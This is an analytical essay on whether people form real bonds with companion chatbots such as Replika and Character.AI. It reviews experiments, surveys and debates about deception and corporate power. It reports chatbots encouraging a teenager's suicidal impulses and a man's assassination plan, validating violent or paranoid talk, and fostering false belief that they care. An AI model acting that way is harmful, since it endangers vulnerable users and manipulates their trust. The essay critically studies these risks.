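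In *10 questions to fall in love with a chatbot*, Szczuka, Mühl and colleagues (2026) tested romantic interest, which the German studies deliberately avoided by pairing heterosexual students with partners of the same gender. The researchers showed 307 people a potential partner's answers to ten closeness-building questions, all written by a language model. Calling the author human or AI did not significantly affect closeness or intimate interest, but how good and humanlike the answers seemed did. This fits Macrine's prediction that close imitation matters whatever users believe. But participants only read a dating profile, so the study concerns initial attraction and not how a chatbot becomes a lover.

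Beliefs may have more influence on what users are willing to say. In *Knowledge cues to human origins facilitate self-disclosure during interactions with chatbots* (2025), participants talked to two chatbots and disclosed more to the one that researchers had falsely introduced as human. In PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, the researchers say the effects were not dramatic, and warn that people judge a chatbot as less friendly when it seems human but falls short of their social expectations. Believing that a chatbot is human could therefore encourage the disclosure that builds closeness, but also raise what users expect of its replies.

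None of these labels directly changes whether people attribute a mind to their partner. Someone told that a partner is an AI may still suspect that it feels something, and someone told that it is human may not think about its feelings at all. The label experiments are therefore stronger evidence against the idea that a bond requires a human partner than against the idea that it requires a mind.

Differences between users offer another way to test whether responsiveness explains the bond. Folk's (2025) University of British Columbia thesis, *When, why and for whom do social chatbots provide feelings*, devotes one chapter to whether individual differences in anthropomorphism predict who connects emotionally with chatbots, and another to whether cultural differences do. People bring these tendencies with them, so a warm reply can't have created them. If people who readily anthropomorphise bonded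 more after receiving identical replies, responsiveness could not be the whole explanation, and Brooks's first step would do more than start the conversation. If they bonded no more than others, the replies would seem to explain most of the bond. *Chatbots as social companions* found positive opinions among people who saw more consciousness in companion chatbots, which points towards the first possibility, but people can have a positive opinion of a product without being attached to it.

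### From a conversation to a relationship

In these experiments, people mostly rated how close they felt after a single exchange, often a short one. Such ratings can show that a feeling has begun, but not whether the person will come back next week, turn to the chatbot in a crisis or miss it when it is gone. A warm reply is also new in a first conversation, and by the hundredth it may have become either a comfort or the guaranteed validation that bored Brooks. Memory plays little part in a first conversation because there are no earlier ones to remember.

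Slightly longer studies do not necessarily find that people come to see a chatbot more as a person. In *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* (2026), 52 people chatted with an AI in a friendly way over several days and also spent a period journaling for comparison. After the chats they rated AI chatbots as more alive (3.28 compared with 3.00), but not as significantly more humanlike or likeable. Likeability should have risen if attention and familiarity reliably turned chatbots into friends. However, several days may be too short, and people who chat because a study requires it may differ from those who choose a companion.

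Aron and colleagues distinguished feeling close from *behaving* close, which involves spending time together, sharing activities and influencing each other's lives. They thought that a brief meeting could produce the feeling, but that the behaviour required a lasting relationship. People can certainly spend time with a chatbot, but mutual influence is more difficult. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* (2025), which draws on more than 50 years of research on close relationships, argues that chatbots can be responsive but ask very little of their users. Brooks could ignore Hope for years without consequences, which he considered an advantage, whereas a human friend would eventually have asked where he had been.

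## When attachment becomes a risk, and whether chatbots deceive

Losing Hope would not have hurt Brooks, because he wasn't attached to her. Many other Replika users discovered in February 2023 that they were attached to their companions. Italy had imposed sanctions on the app over concerns that children might see erotic content, and its maker, Luka, responded by removing that content for everyone, which hurt another group of vulnerable people. In *Chatbots as social companions*, the Princeton researchers Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano recount that chatbots that had taken part in sexual role-play now called their users' suggestions gross. Many users felt their chatbot's personality had changed, and for some the change was like a real breakup.

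Luka restored erotic role-play the following month, but only for people who had joined before February. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined the company €5 million. Luka still introduces Replika on its website as "The AI companion who cares", according to the American consumer group Public Citizen.

Brooks thinks the grief is easy to explain, because these users had bonded through the same exchanges that people use with each other. He worried about who controls such a bond. Human partners can also change or leave, but no company can alter thousands of them overnight. Character.AI has since made a change like this. After the mother of a 14-year-old who had died sued the company, it capped use by under-18s at two hours a day, banned open-ended chats for them and began phasing out their access. Psychiatric Times (2026) reports that young users filled forums with grief about losing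 the only "person" who listened to them. The restrictions may well have been right, since the boy's chatbot had encouraged him to act on suicidal impulses, but even a justified change can hurt people who are already attached.

### Subscriptions and advertising

In 2023 Brooks preferred that companion apps charge subscriptions, hoping that paying users would get more privacy. His reasoning has some merit, because a company funded by advertising makes money by knowing its users' secrets and keeping them talking, whereas a subscription at least gives it another source of income.

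But Replika gives little support to the idea. Mozilla Foundation's *Replika*, a privacy review, found that the app accepted "11111111" as a password and forced visitors to its website to accept tracking cookies. Paying doesn't give users much control either. Romance was a subscriber feature, so the people who lost it in 2023 had been paying for it. A subscription also gives the company power over attached users. *Intimacy capitalism*, a net.wars blog post, describes a service that ends your relationship when you stop paying, and compares the company's power to that of a spirit medium over a client who believes the medium is their only link to a dead relative.

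By 2026 Brooks was much gloomier. In his newsletter he discussed a Lancet article about OpenAI's plan to put ads in the free and cheap versions of ChatGPT. He wrote in *Artificial Intimacy News #18* that he expected chatbots to be like "social media on steroids" and to do at least as much damage. In the same issue, he noted that Meta and YouTube had lost a major trial over social media addiction.

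He also continued to see benefits. In that newsletter he welcomed research by Irfan Wahyudi on how virtual friends help Indonesian migrant workers in Hong Kong, who face difficult working, financial and social conditions. He called it "wonderful, if also daunting" to see. The two views are compatible, because a domestic worker far from home may be better off with a chatbot to talk to even though the company that runs it may exploit her need for it.

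In his 2024 paper in The Quarterly Review of Biology, "How Might Artificial Intelligence Influence Human Evolution?", Brooks described how a helpful technology can turn harmful. He compared people and AI to two species that each provide something the other needs, and warned that such partners can evolve into parasites. He argued that social media began as a useful way to stay in touch, then took so much attention that many users lacked time for sleep and other people. He thought AI might affect friendship, intimacy and trust over many generations, because these are the traits it engages most deeply. For example, people might evolve to feel less lonely without human company, and so become more solitary. According to SciTechDaily's *Are Smaller Brains the Future?* (2024), he also predicted selection on attention spans, personality types and susceptibility to mood disorders. But he expected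 the genetic effects to be small compared with the effects on culture and on people's present happiness. Natural selection works only through differences in reproduction, so a chatbot that made someone miserable without changing how many children they had would have no genetic effect.

### Do companions leave people better or worse off?

Replika's users mostly thought it did them good. Guingrich and Graziano surveyed 82 regular users, recruited through Reddit, and 135 people in the United States and Britain who didn't use it. Participants rated how a relationship with the chatbot affected them, or would affect them, on a scale from 1 (very harmful) to 7 (very helpful).

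| Effect on | Users | Non-users, imagining it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Social interactions | 5.16 | 3.86 |
| Relationships with family and friends | 4.84 | 3.80 |
| Self-esteem | 5.57 | 4.15 |

One user said the time spent caring for a Replika had probably prevented two suicides. Another said the chatbot was a reminder of what human contact is like, and that this sometimes made them really sad. On average, users were neutral about whether depending on the chatbot a lot would be good or bad.

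Among users, the correlation between the consciousness they attributed to Replika and the social benefit they reported was 0.44, which is fairly strong for a survey. But users chose to take part, and the sample didn't include people who had tried Replika and given up on it. The survey also ran in January and February 2023, so some people may have answered before Luka removed the erotic content and others afterwards. The best reason for caution is that non-users' answers also showed a correlation, of 0.28, even though they had received no benefits. Part of the link must therefore reflect how people feel about the *idea* of a companion chatbot.

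To address some of these problems, Guingrich and Graziano later ran a randomised trial, reported in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025). One group chatted with a companion bot and another played word games, each for at least 10 minutes a day for three weeks. No single effect applied to everyone. Chatbot users reported a growing desire to connect with other people over the first two weeks, which would be unexpected if the chatbot were simply replacing them. The effects on people's social lives seemed to depend on how much they anthropomorphised the chatbot. This explanation is less secure than the comparison between the two groups, because researchers can randomly assign people to an activity but not to anthropomorphise.

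The most worrying evidence comes from Character.AI, where users talk to fictional characters, romantic partners and mentors, or create their own. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults who had used it for more than a month. Nature Human Behaviour published the study in 2026 as *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*. Participants answered six questions about their well-being, on matters such as life satisfaction and loneliness, and 237 of them also donated their chat histories. Many were attached to the chatbots. On a seven-point scale of agreement, participants gave an average answer of 5.01 when asked whether they would be sorry if the chatbots were no longer available.

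People who used chatbots mainly for companionship had lower well-being than those who used them mainly for other things (a coefficient of −0.48), although heavier use in general went with higher well-being (0.27). Self-disclosure had opposite associations in the two groups. Among people with other main uses, well-being was 0.08 higher for each standard deviation of extra willingness to disclose. Among companionship seekers, the estimated association was 0.38 lower, at −0.30. This gives some reason to doubt that disclosing to a chatbot does people good the way disclosing to friends does.

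The result is not very solid. Only 11.8% of participants, about 133 people, chose companionship as their main use. When Zhang and colleagues instead counted the 51% who described their chatbot in words such as "friend" or "partner", the additional association with disclosure shrank to −0.11 and was no longer statistically significant. They couldn't get a reliable estimate from the chat histories.

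A survey taken at one time also cannot show that disclosure made anyone unhappy, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot establish cause. Of the most revealing conversations, 60.8% concerned emotional distress and 18.0% concerned suicidal thoughts. Someone who is already suffering has more painful things to disclose, and perhaps fewer people to tell. The people who donated their chats also had lower well-being than those who didn't, so these conversations probably overstate how troubled the average user is.

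Stanford University (2026) reports one of their possible explanations, that chatbots cannot share personal information in return as people do. Chatbots can produce such information, as the invented students in the German experiments did, but a user who knows it is made up may get less from it.

Stanford HAI's publicity piece *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) goes further than the paper when it suggests that people with few friends are at particular risk. They were more likely to seek companionship from chatbots, but the study found no evidence that the link between companionship and well-being was worse for them. In the researchers' model of overall use, the association between heavy use and higher well-being was stronger for people with small social networks. Zhang and colleagues interpret the same figures as a sign that heavy chatbot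 use may weaken the benefits of having friends, and the data fit either reading.

A follow-up gives slightly better evidence about cause. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who disclosed more in the first survey did not have significantly lower well-being in the second, once the researchers accounted for their earlier well-being and current disclosure. But people who disclosed more in the second survey spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. Together, these two links give a tiny indirect association between disclosure and well-being, about −0.02 standard deviations.

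Zhang and colleagues interpret this as chatbots displacing human company. That may be right, but they measured time with other people only in the second survey, so it's equally possible that people lost touch with friends first and then turned to chatbots. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants were also missing from that survey, mostly because they had left the recruitment platform, and statistical corrections can only partly make up for their absence.

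In the follow-up, people who had used the chatbots more intensively at the start later used them more for companionship and disclosed more to them. This fits Brooks's view that friendship develops through many ordinary exchanges. But early disclosure did not significantly predict later companionship, which counts against the idea that confiding in a chatbot is what makes it a friend.

### What counts as deceiving the user

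A chatbot could deceive people or harm them without doing both. Whether it deceives them depends on what they come to believe.

The simplest deception is making people believe a machine is human, as when a program on a dating site poses as a local teacher. People who download an app called an AI companion usually don't think it's human, and a clear label should correct those who do.

People can also know they are talking to a program and still falsely believe it cares about them. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research in which Replika users described the chatbot as a sentient partner with emotional needs and felt obligations towards it. Replika's slogan encourages this belief, and labelling the product as AI does nothing to correct it, because the slogan already includes that label.

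Finally, people may respond with real feeling without believing anything false. brennan.day's *lovebombing psychosis and murder*, a blog post, quotes a man who accepts that the feelings of his companion, Sol, aren't genuine, but says that the feelings within such relationships are "undoubtedly real". It is odd to call this deception when he knows Sol's feelings aren't genuine. Two lines in an optical illusion can likewise still look unequal to someone who has measured them and knows they are the same length. But a company can still take advantage of a person's feelings for a chatbot, even if that person has no false beliefs about it.

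Brooks himself found Hope caring while denying that she had any feelings, but his general statements leave open what users believe. His essay "The sociopath in your pocket" (June 2025) opens with a woman called Bel, who slowly falls in love as steady conversation with Cy wears down her reservations. The title suggests that users wrongly believe the machine cares, because a sociopath succeeds by seeming to feel what he doesn't. Still, Brooks's concern about companies doesn't depend on users being wrong, since Replika subscribers who knew their companions were software were also hurt.

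### Turkle, Suleyman and the word "I"

Sherry Turkle defines deception much more broadly. In her 2026 book, as Cooperman reports, she argues that a program deceives whenever it says "I", and calls this "the original sin of artificial intimacy". She says that people who name their cars supply the personality themselves, whereas a chatbot's behavior pushes people to treat it as sentient and caring.

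That distinction is good, but the pronoun is a strange way to draw it. "I can't open that file" hardly persuades anyone that a program has an inner life. "I missed you" might, but "Replika missed you" would be just as misleading. Turkle has a stronger case against the claims that tend to come with the pronoun, especially claims to empathy, which she regards as pretence.

Turkle also argues that chatbots could do harm even if nobody were deceived. Real friends disagree with us and have tiresome needs of their own, and she thinks this friction makes bonds strong. She describes an eight-year-old boy in Chicago who talks to ChatGPT and to his grandparents in China on the same phone, and sees both as personalities he can reach through it. Turkle fears that children who grow up with such undemanding company won't learn to give anything back. Brooks also missed disagreement when he talked to Hope,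 but he was an adult with plenty of human relationships to compare her with. Neither Guingrich and Graziano's studies nor Zhang's tested children, so they can't show whether Turkle's fear is justified.

She adds that chatbots designed for empathy and engagement did the most harm in the cases she examined, because they overlooked paranoia and treated violent language as empowering. Guingrich and Graziano mention a man whose Replika encouraged his existing plan to assassinate Queen Elizabeth. Individual cases like this show that a sympathetic chatbot can be dangerous, but they don't show how often this happens.

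Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI starts from nearly the same view of human nature as Brooks. In *We mustn't let AI hack our empathy circuits*, Suleyman (2026) argues that people evolved to imagine agency everywhere, so they project an inner life onto a system that imitates intention and empathy well enough. He blames developers for deliberately building that impression with features such as emotional language and long-term memory, and wants them to engineer it out. He thinks a chatbot should never say that it suffers and should keep reminding its user that it isn't sentient. His largest fear is that society will split over whether machines deserve rights if enough people become convinced that their AI systems suffer or love them.

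If the social response is a reflex, reminders alone may not do much. Changing what the chatbot says about itself seems more promising, and Guingrich and Graziano's survey gives some reason to think this needn't spoil the experience. Perceived human likeness predicted reported benefits better than perceived consciousness did, and perceived consciousness added nothing to the prediction once the researchers accounted for human likeness. A companion might stay warm and humanlike without pretending to have feelings, though only an experiment could show whether users would value it as much.

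Suleyman's proposal would do less to address the problem that concerns Brooks most. A chatbot that never claimed to feel anything could still learn which topics keep a lonely person talking, and an advertiser would pay for the result.
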